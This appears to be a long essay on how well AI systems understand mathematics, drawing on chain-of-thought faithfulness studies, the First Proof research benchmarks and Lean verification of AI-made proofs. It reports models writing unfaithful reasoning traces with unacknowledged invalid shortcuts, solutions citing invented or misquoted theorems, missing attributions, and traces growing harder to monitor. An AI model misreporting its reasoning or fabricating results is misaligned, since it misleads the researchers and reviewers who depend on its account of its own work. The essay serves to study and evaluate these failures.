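Such hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without them in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). In one experiment, they asked models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Models sometimes answered no to both, with different arguments. By a fairly strict criterion, this happened in 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned briefly before answering.

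Arcuschin and colleagues also examined solutions to 215 Putnam problems whose answers are hard to guess. They kept only solutions with the correct answer and had a model check every step. It looked for obviously invalid deductions that helped reach the answer and that the solution never admitted. A researcher then reviewed each flagged solution. The table shows how many correct answers relied on a confirmed shortcut of this kind:

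| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 4% (the same model with reasoning switched on) |
| DeepSeek | 4% (V3) | 1% (R1) |
| Alibaba | about 20% (Qwen 72B) | 1% (QwQ 32B Preview) |

These rates come from small counts: 13 of 69 solutions for Claude without reasoning, 5 of 114 with it, and 2 of 172 for DeepSeek-R1. Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds.

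One example comes from the 2024 Putnam competition, held after the models' training. The problem asks for which positive integers *n* the equation

2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ*

has a solution in positive integers. Claude found one for *n* = 1. For *n* = 2 it tried a single pair of values, which failed, and then wrote that a careful examination had ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. The answer, *n* = 1, is correct, but the trace contains no such examination.

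One proof for *n* = 2 uses remainders on division by 3. A square leaves 0 or 1, so 2*a*² leaves 0 or 2 and 4*c*² leaves 0 or 1. Since 3*b*² leaves 0, the other two remainders must be equal, so both are 0, and *a* and *c* are multiples of 3. Then 3*b*² is a multiple of 9, so *b* is also a multiple of 3. Dividing *a*, *b* and *c* by 3 gives a smaller solution, and one could repeat this forever, which is impossible with positive integers. For larger *n*, a similar argument shows that all three numbers must be even.

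Claude's trace may be unfaithful, or it may just be bad mathematics. If Claude generalised from one failed example, the trace reports its reasoning fairly accurately, apart from the imaginary examination. If it had already settled on the answer some other way, the trace leaves that out. The researchers had Claude solve the 13 problems with confirmed shortcuts twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained shortcuts, and only five of those reached the correct answer, compared with eight of the nine without shortcuts. If Claude had already known the answers, it should have done better, so many of the shortcuts were probably guesses.

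In separate sessions, Claude flagged as illogical 17 of the 21 confirmed shortcut steps in its own solutions, but only 88 of the 1,240 other steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the same pattern in ProofGrid, where models used steps in their proofs that they rejected when shown them in isolation. A model that can spot an error when asked may not have noticed it while writing, so these results are weak evidence of deliberate concealment.

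These models date from early 2025 or before. The strongest models of late 2026 appear to do more of their work without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The less a trace contains, the less it can reveal about how the model found a solution. This does not mean that the traces contain more false statements, since a model can leave out a step without misreporting it, as a mathematician does when omitting a routine calculation.

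### Whether a mismatch counts against understanding

Haiku's account of 36 + 59 correctly explains why the sum is 95 but misreports how Haiku found it. Asking Haiku how it got 95 tests its knowledge of its own computation. A model could answer that question badly and still do well on one that tests knowledge of addition, such as why carrying works.

People have the same weakness. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choice by its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

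In a 1998 study, Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern gave German second-graders problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have done the calculation, evidently because they had noticed that the fives cancel, but at first they still said they had added and subtracted. Someone who judged these children only by their explanations would underestimate what they understood.

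The comparison with people is inconclusive, however, because a student who has just carried a 1 on paper can usually say so. Teachers rely on this when they ask students to show their working. If a model produces explanations by imitating textbooks, a fluent explanation from it is weaker evidence than a student's that the ideas in it guided the solution. Reciting the plan of a proof would not count as understanding the proof under Hamami and Morris's definition.

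A reasoning trace also differs from an explanation given afterwards, because the model reads the trace as it continues. Researchers can cut a trace short, insert an error or reword it, and see whether the final answer changes. If it does, the answer depends on the written text. Such dependence is more likely for a long proof than for a two-digit sum, which Haiku can do in one step. Even when the answer depends on the trace, the model may have chosen individual steps for reasons it did not write down.

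A model's false report of its method is poor evidence that it doesn't understand the mathematics. Such a report is a stronger reason not to use written reasoning to rule out recall or guessing, because a model can write a convincing derivation of an answer it found another way. A reader can still check whether a proof is valid without knowing where it came from.

### How far the tools reach

Lindsey and colleagues say their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism. The method doesn't explain how a model selects the earlier words it draws on, so it could not show why Haiku used the hint about the cosine. Each graph also covers only one output token, and a proof can run to thousands of tokens.

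These studies traced how models do short tasks, such as adding numbers, recalling simple facts and writing lines of verse. None traced an olympiad-level or research-level argument. Tracing one with the same method would require linking thousands of graphs and finding features for ideas much more abstract than "ends in 5".

Two leading research groups have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's team would concentrate on work likely to improve AI safety within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at several levels of detail. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more optimistic. It argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models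 with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers who knew what each neuron responds to would still have to explain how neurons combine to produce a proof.

Newer tools read a model's internal activity without tracing every step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. A good reconstruction shows that the description carries information, but the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) presents an improved tool for finding intermediate results that a model uses in its reasoning. Such a tool might show that a model had reached an answer before it began to write the proof.

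Researchers could also adapt the Texas experiment to Euclid's proof. They would look for a feature representing the fact that no prime on the list divides *N*, and check whether it is active in both the original proof and the version for primes of the form 4*k* + 3. If the model uses the same idea in both, suppressing this feature should disrupt both proofs. If suppressing it disrupts only the new version, the model has probably memorised the original.

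## Research problems whose solutions are held back

Research problems with held-back solutions are a stricter test than an olympiad, because no model can have memorised the proofs and specialists can grade the whole argument without knowing which system wrote it. The best-documented test is First Proof, which a group of mathematicians ran three times in 2026. By October the best system solved nine of the ten problems. The referees' comments are more informative about understanding than the scores, because they describe where a solution's ideas came from and which steps it left out.

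### The first batch

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) released its first ten questions on 5 February 2026. The team took them from their own research, where most were lemmas, small results used to prove a larger theorem. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less. The team posted the proofs in encrypted form and made them readable on 13 February, so anyone had about a week to try the questions with any AI system.

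Nobody could verify how much help the systems received. OpenAI's in-house models worked for a week with feedback from mathematicians, and the company's chief scientist thought six of the ten solutions were probably correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. OpenAI called its supervision limited but said people had sometimes suggested retrying strategies that looked fruitful. The First Proof team did not formally grade any of the attempts.

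In the team's own tests, Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro worked without help and solved two questions between them. Both questions were closely related to published work. One came from Tamara Kolda, an applied mathematician, who found that the AI solution was faster than her own. Kolda explains in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that the two systems' answers were suspiciously similar, so she looked for a common source. She found the main idea in a published paper that neither system had cited.

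Some failures came from answering an easier question. Lauren Williams of Harvard asked for a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random between states, with each jump depending only on the current state. She gave formulas for the share of time the chain should spend in each state in the long run, and required that the chain's rules not use those formulas.

The models proposed the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard recipe that can produce any shares but needs them as input. Suppose state A should have a share of 2/3 and state B a share of 1/3. The recipe is to move from B to A every time and from A to B half the time. The jumps in the two directions then balance:

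2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1

But the 1/2 in the recipe is just the ratio of the two shares, so the answer breaks Williams's condition. Some models replaced the formulas with equivalent ones, which hides the problem but doesn't solve it. In another question, Paul Nelson asked for one function that works in every case, and some attempts found a different function for each case. A solver who understood what made these questions hard would not have accepted these answers.

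### How the second batch worked

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran all the tests for the June batch themselves. They asked mathematicians for solved, unpublished problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had a proof of at most eight pages. Another expert checked each human proof. The contributors also wrote a statement in advance about how new their argument was, how it worked and how hard the problem had been.

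Only systems built on publicly available models could enter, which excluded Google's mathematics system Aletheia and the unreleased models of the AI companies. Each system received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours, with no human input after the start. The organisers then gave the solutions random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and 30 specialists met at Harvard to referee them. Two or three referees read each solution, and the editors turned their reports into one of four verdicts:

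- Essentially flawless, where any disagreement is about style.
- Minor revisions, where another expert could make the corrections without anyone needing to check them.
- Major revisions, where the approach may work but repairing it would take significant effort.
- Reject, where the approach is not clearly salvageable.

The top two verdicts counted as a pass. Bad writing or missing citations could not push a correct solution below minor revisions, so a pass is a judgement about the mathematics.

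| System | Main model | Passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil, from the makers of IMProofBench | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot, from UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, without a harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil submitted nothing for the sixth problem because of errors in OpenAI's service, which left 39 solutions to grade. Momus also had technical trouble. The editors judged five solutions essentially flawless and asked for minor revisions to 12 and major revisions to three. They rejected the other 19. At least one solution passed for seven of the ten problems.

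The contributors' statements make it possible to compare the systems' success with the effort the problems had cost people:

| Problem | Contributors' account of the difficulty | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | 4 of 4 |
| Computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| Metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| Von Neumann algebras | Two or three weeks for a strong graduate student | 0 of 4 |
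| Stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| Lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

The problem people solved fastest was also the easiest for the systems, but otherwise the order of difficulty for the systems had little in common with how long people took. Two systems solved the lattice problem, which had taken two mathematicians months, while none solved the geometry problem. Although the times are rough and include false starts, they are a reason not to assume that a system that solves one hard problem could solve everything people find easier.

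### Adapting a published proof

The second problem came from Richard Schwartz of Brown University. Giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends makes a Möbius band, but a strip that is too short for its width will not bend far enough. Schwartz proved in a 2025 paper that a strip one unit wide must be longer than √3 units (about 1.73), which settled a question that had been open for almost 50 years.

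For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper with a surface made of triangles that change size. One edge of each triangle lies along the border of the band and gets shorter, while the other two get longer. The limit is still √3, but the 2025 theorem does not cover this case because it is about paper, which bends without stretching. Schwartz expected a system either to find its own proof or to recognise the earlier article as relevant, understand its argument and translate it to the new surface.

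Momus applied the theorem directly, which doesn't work. The other three systems adapted the proof and passed. Adapting a proof requires knowing which steps still hold in the new setting, as when someone who understands Euclid's proof extends it to primes of the form 4*k* + 3. This is some evidence that the three systems could use Schwartz's argument and had not just stored its conclusion, but it is no evidence that they could have found the argument. Schwartz thought that a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, but that without it the work might take years.

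ProofCouncil's solution also followed the 2025 paper closely, line by line in places, and used its terminology and even its labels B, T, D and H without citing it. Moonshot didn't cite the paper either, and ChatGPT cited it only as background for the other half of the solution. A journal would probably have rejected ProofCouncil's solution immediately for omitting the citation. The omission makes the system's contribution harder to judge, because a reader who didn't know the paper would think the central idea was new, although the proof is no less valid. ProofCouncil did contribute a construction of its own from six triangles, which surprised both referees.

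### New arguments

Held-back problems can also reveal arguments that their contributors did not have. The clearest case is the problem on stochastic equations, which describes something like a string that moves at random and gets a sharp push wherever its height is zero. The contributors asked whether the string can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. They had ruled out several classical methods because the push is so abrupt, and used more specialised ones to show that the string cannot.

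ProofCouncil found an estimate that controlled the push well enough for a classical method to work after all. It also proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors had. All three referees rated the solution essentially flawless. Recall is a poor explanation for the success, because the contributors' proof was unpublished and ProofCouncil's argument was different. A long search could still explain it, since ProofCouncil's attempt cost $313, while an attempt with ChatGPT alone cost $11 and failed.

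The third problem shows a system going further than people in one direction and less far in another. It concerns weights *w*₁, …, *wₘ* that add up to 1. Each weight counts with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the question is for which *p* the total *S* of the counted weights always satisfies

Pr(*S* ≥ *p*) ≥ *p*

Small examples rule out many values of *p*. With two weights of 1/2 and *p* between 1/2 and 1, *S* reaches *p* only if both count, which has probability *p*², less than *p*. With three weights of 1/3 and *p* between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two have to count, which has probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, again less than *p*. That leaves 1/2, 1 and the values up to 1/3.

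Nobody knows the full answer. The contributors, Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, proved the inequality for *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶ by connecting it to a 1980s conjecture about sums of real numbers. ProofCouncil missed this connection, although its main tool was a special case of that conjecture in slightly different form. It proved the inequality for *p* = 1/*k* with any positive whole number *k*, and for *p* = 2/*k* with *k* at least 6. The second family appears to be new. The referees passed the solution, which made real progress without the idea that the contributors considered most important.

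Some successes come from persistence. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford told Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, that one system carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. Carrying out a long calculation correctly takes ability, but it is weaker evidence of understanding than finding an argument that makes the calculation unnecessary.

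### Routine steps in detail, hard steps left out

Referees repeatedly complained that many solutions worked through routine steps meticulously but passed over the difficult ones. In an otherwise correct solution, Moonshot justified that (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. On a problem about matroids, which generalise linear independence, ChatGPT wrote at length about easy material but covered the crucial step with a vague paragraph about standard arguments, citing works that were important in the field but irrelevant to the claim.

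The models often filled the same gap with invented or misquoted results. On the geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove. It attributed the theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but the paper contains no such theorem. On the problem about weights, ChatGPT and Moonshot both relied on two lemmas that do not appear in the sources they cited, and one is close to an open conjecture.

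In several of these solutions, the system had evidently located the difficulty. The theorem attributed to Guth was exactly what the proof needed. On the stochastic equation, ChatGPT stated that the key point was to show that a property holds for every starting position, but then cited a result that guarantees it only for almost every position, which allows exceptions. Errors at the hard step, like the invented theorems in olympiad proofs, suggest some grasp of the plan, but the systems either failed to detect that the step was still missing or did not report it.

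OpenAI's prompt may have encouraged this, because it told ChatGPT to work very hard and not to return until it had a complete proof. The harnesses sometimes reported failure more openly. ProofCouncil stated clearly that it had not proved Guth's result, and its partial solution contained some of the ideas in the human proof, though not the most original one.

Correct solutions could also be poor explanations. One referee wrote that ChatGPT's proof about lattices followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". By Hamami and Morris's definition, a reader must still reconstruct the plan of such a proof to understand it. None of the systems' passing solutions to the geometry and topology problems included a figure, although mathematicians in those fields depend on figures.

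Three problems received no pass. Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team told Castelvecchi (2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*) that some attempts lacked one critical, unexpected idea and others had the right structure but failed in the details. Williams thought that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. This fits the idea that the systems depend on published methods, but with only three failures it is hard to tell whether the cause was distance from the literature or the general difficulty of the problems. People also depend on published methods and find new problems hard when they are far from the literature.

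### The third batch

The October batch had ten new problems, and the human proofs could be up to 12 pages long. The systems again had 24 hours and no human help. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the five entrants, including the first built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The correctness score ran from −1 to 1, with zero for submitting nothing, and a solution counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. This made a wrong proof worse than an admission of failure. The results appear in Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*:

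| System | Main models | Correct | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, with four others | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 0 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, open-weight | 0 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and GPT-6 Astra's cost $36. ProofCouncil solved two more problems, so each additional solution cost over $900. Using a harness did not always help. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than the model alone. Humanize cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system.

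First Proof says ProofCouncil's nine passes are two more than in June, although the June verdicts show six. It apparently includes the lattice problem in the June total, because the organisers thought ProofCouncil would probably have solved it without the technical fault.

Siege was the only system to decline problems. Three of its five submissions were correct, so submitting them raised its total score, at least if correct proofs scored near 1 and incorrect ones near −1. It is unknown whether Siege was right to decline the other five, because nobody saw what it would have submitted. Even though it declined problems, its submissions were correct less often than those of GPT-6 Astra, which answered every problem.

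Attribution improved after June but remained weak. Referees judged the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. They gave about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions a negative average score for exposition. The best system could prove nearly everything in this batch but often explained its proofs poorly. A person who wrote this badly might still understand the mathematics, so the poor exposition limits what readers can learn from the proofs more than it counts against the system's understanding.

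The UCLA group later tried the October problems with a new harness, Ansatz, which had no web access. By the group's count, Ansatz also solved nine, but this is not comparable with ProofCouncil's nine because another language model compared the results with the published answers and no specialist refereed the proofs. When the group let Ansatz run past its original time limit on the remaining two problems, it solved one of them.

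### FrontierMath, IMProofBench and Benchmarks in Leipzig

First Proof publishes its problems, solutions and referees' reports, so outsiders can check the verdicts, but each problem can be used as a held-back test only once. Epoch AI instead keeps all but a few of FrontierMath's several hundred problems private and asks only for a final answer, so a program can grade any number of models on them.

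Keeping solutions secret also requires trusting whoever has access to them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI then disclosed that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some contributors had not known. Epoch AI said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on them, and that Epoch AI was preparing a separate set that OpenAI would not see.

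The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. It was a different model from the one tested in December, and the December test had used more computing power, so this result does not show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. But outsiders had no way to check whether it had. Older scores are hard to compare with new ones because Epoch AI has since revised or removed many of the problems.

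IMProofBench keeps its problems private, and GPT-5.4 solved about half of them. A program grades the answers to follow-up questions, and mathematicians judge the proofs. The graders can recognise a good argument with a wrong final result, or a bad argument with a correct one. But outsiders cannot examine the problems, whereas they can examine First Proof's.

According to *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), Benchmarks in Leipzig consists of 100 research-level questions from 49 mathematicians, and each question has a unique, well-defined answer. A larger collection gives more precise scores. For a system that solves half the problems, the standard error is about 5 percentage points with 100 questions and 16 with ten. But requiring a unique answer excludes most of what mathematicians prove, including Schwartz's problem, which included the answer, √3, in the question.

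### How far the results reach

Ten problems are too few to rank systems that are close together. If a system has the same chance of solving each problem of this kind, a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a chance between about 56% and nearly 100%, and a score of seven with a chance between 35% and 93%. Even if ProofCouncil solved everything that GPT-6 Astra did and two more, an exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.5, so the difference could easily be chance. The change from June to October is uncertain for the same reason, and because the problems were different each time.

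The choice of problems affects the scores in both directions. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several models, including less powerful versions of GPT-5.5, with a limit of 30 minutes. None of these models solved any of the ten. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's five passes were therefore all on problems that the less powerful versions had failed, and it might do better on an ordinary sample of lemmas. On the other hand, every problem had a short proof and a clear, self-contained statement. Researchers usually start without knowing whether a statement is true or whether it can be proved in eight pages.

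Contributors also did part of the work of solving their problems when they wrote them. In Gilbert's *First Proof, Second Proof*, a participant in the June preparations describes how contributors reworded their problems to get the most out of the models. One contributor found that the models could solve his problem once he had phrased it suitably. Finding that phrasing can require as much understanding as the proof.

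First Proof does not test whether AI can choose research questions or develop theories. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's process for reshaping them. The organisers said in June that they had no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Gilbert reports that during the preparations, a young mathematician informally gave the models several recent papers from his field and asked for follow-up questions. Answering one of those questions would have made a publishable paper.

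## Checking a claimed solution to an open problem

Mathematicians checking a claimed solution to an open problem have no known proof to compare it with. They have to find out whether the solution is correct, whether it answers the problem people actually posed, and whether someone had already published the answer.

Mathematicians can check whether a claimed solution is correct by calculating, by reading the proof, or by having a computer check a formal version of it. Which method they can use usually depends on the form of the solution. In 2026, AI systems produced a well-known example for each method.

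### Calculation: the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is about polynomial maps. A polynomial map takes a list of *n* numbers and computes another list of *n* numbers from them, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example with *n* = 2 is

(*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*)

The polynomial map (*x*, *y*) → (*x* + *y*², *y*) has a polynomial inverse, (*x*, *y*) → (*x* − *y*², *y*). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map enlarges or shrinks small regions around each point. For this map, it is 1 everywhere. Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant. The Jacobian conjecture was that any polynomial map with a nonzero constant Jacobian determinant also has a polynomial inverse.

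To refute it, one needs a map whose determinant is a non-zero constant but which sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. We can see what such a map looks like in clock arithmetic with only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. With one variable, the determinant is the derivative. The map *x* → *x* + *x*² has the derivative 1 + 2*x*, which is always 1 because 2 counts as 0. But the map sends both 0 and 1 to 0, since 1 + 1² = 1 + 1 = 0.

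This trick fails for ordinary numbers, but by July 2026 people working with Anthropic's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample in three dimensions. Checking it takes two calculations, which a computer algebra program can do almost instantly. The program multiplies out the determinant to confirm that all the variables cancel, then substitutes the two points to confirm that the results agree. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the check is quick, although brute force would have been very unlikely to find the map. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension, but the two-dimensional case needs a separate argument.

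Few solutions are as easy to check as a simple counterexample. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted counterexamples for only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release, and some counterexamples need long proofs.

### Reading: the unit distance conjecture

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture is one example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of 1, each point away from the edge has four others at distance 1. Shrinking the grid so that a longer distance becomes one unit can give more pairs. For example, 65 = 8² + 1² = 7² + 4², so each point far enough from the edge of the original grid has 16 others at distance √65, reached by moving 8 steps along one axis and 1 along the other, or 7 and 4. If the grid is shrunk by a factor of √65, these points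 are one unit away. Counting 16 for each point counts every pair twice, so *n* points give nearly 8*n* pairs when *n* is large.

Larger grids contain distances that allow even more such moves, but the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough.

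A disproof needs arrangements of ever more points that exceed this bound for one fixed ε. Counting the pairs in a single arrangement cannot disprove the conjecture, however many points it has, because the conjecture allows exceptions up to some unknown *n*. So somebody has to read the argument that covers all the arrangements. OpenAI announced its model's disproof on 20 May 2026, and nine mathematicians from outside the company verified it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

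The philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover, who wants to establish a claim, and a sceptic, who resists it until the argument leaves no choice. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman applies her account to mathematics in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). An author anticipates the sceptic's objections while writing a proof, and colleagues raise the ones the author missed.

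Even sceptical readers miss errors, and several published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture turned out to be wrong. If nine readers each had a 20% chance of missing a given mistake, independently of the others, all nine would miss it about once in two million cases. But mathematicians with the same training tend to accept the same plausible steps, so the real risk is higher.

Reading a proof is also slow. On 20 November 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Williams reported that mathematicians were still working through it four days later. By then they had accepted Levent Alpöge's proof of the same theorem, which was too long for anyone to read.

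### Formal proof: the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for numbers *s* above 1, and it has a standard extension to all other complex numbers except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2. Alpöge announced his proof without a paper in ordinary language, so others had to work out what a successful check of his 17 million lines of Lean would establish.

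Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard had set out four questions on his blog, Xena, for anyone judging a Lean proof, especially one written by AI. One is whether the formal statement matches the problem. The other three, which Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes in full, are whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof.

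Compiling a proof means running Lean over all of its code to see whether it reports an error. This can be hard in practice. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof compiled without errors. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran these checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company whose model helped write the proof. But dozens of other people also compiled the files and obtained the same exported proof.

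Code can compile without proving anything of interest. Lean lets users add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof, so somebody could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Users can also write `sorry` in place of a missing proof. Lean therefore records which axioms each theorem depends on. Its three built-in axioms are known to be consistent, according to the *Axioms* page of its manual. One of them allows a proof to pick an element from any nonempty collection. Alpöge's theorem depends only on these three axioms.

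This record has exposed false proofs before. Some of the proofs in a 2025 paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean, relied on a bug that filled gaps with `sorry` without warning. In a discussion started by Rute (*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, 2025), Niels Voss noted that checking the axioms would have revealed the problem.

KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that a definition somewhere in the millions of lines could also change what the final statement means. To rule this out, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Two independent programs compared this file with Alpöge's and confirmed that he had proved exactly that statement.

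### Bugs in the checker

Buzzard's question about kernel bugs had become urgent in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

Lean accepted the disproof because its kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The same bug allowed a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows. De Moura (2026) wrote in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of it being reported.

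The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda checked the part that the official kernel skipped, but the copy in use was a week old and had a different bug. The disproof exploited both bugs by using an expression that the old nanoda accepted in the part that the official kernel skipped. A newer version of nanoda would have rejected it, so De Moura advises users to keep all their checkers up to date.

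In October, Lean's developers added a checker called con-leche, along with a proof that it is correct. Joachim Breitner supervised the Claude models that wrote both. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. Compiler bugs could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also made con-ron, a version in another programming language (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). An error would then have to get past two unrelated compilers.

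These precautions may be stronger than the threat requires. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had told it to.

Sutherland's results for the Riemann proof on the evening of 20 November were as follows:

| Checker | Result |
|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel, file by file | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole proof in 28 minutes |
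| con-leche | Accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes |
| lean4lean | Accepted all files, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

The con-leche version that came with Lean at the time did not support one definition in the proof and gave no verdict, so Sutherland used a newer version. Nanoda and con-leche checked an exported list of proof steps, about 62 gigabytes in size, so any harmful code in the original files could not affect them. The official kernel had not yet finished checking that list. When the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their full confidence in the argument the next day, none of Alpöge's readers had followed all of it.

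### Whether it is the stated problem

All these checks can succeed for the wrong theorem. Buzzard gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. Suppose someone writes in Lean that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3,

*aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*

This statement is false, even though it looks right. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement still compiles because Lean only checks that it is meaningful. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive fixes it.

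Buzzard's mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement in Lean. Mistakes that make a hard problem easy are more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately made one when stating Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the two primes to add up exactly to the target, Karazoupis required their sum minus the target to be 0. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. The pair 3 and 3 therefore works for every even number from 6 upwards, such as 20, because 6 − 20 counts as 0.

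Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the altered statement is true. When Karazoupis tested the pair against ordinary arithmetic, it failed for all 999,998 even numbers except 6. A careful reader of the statement could have caught this, so the risk depends largely on how much code a reader has to understand.

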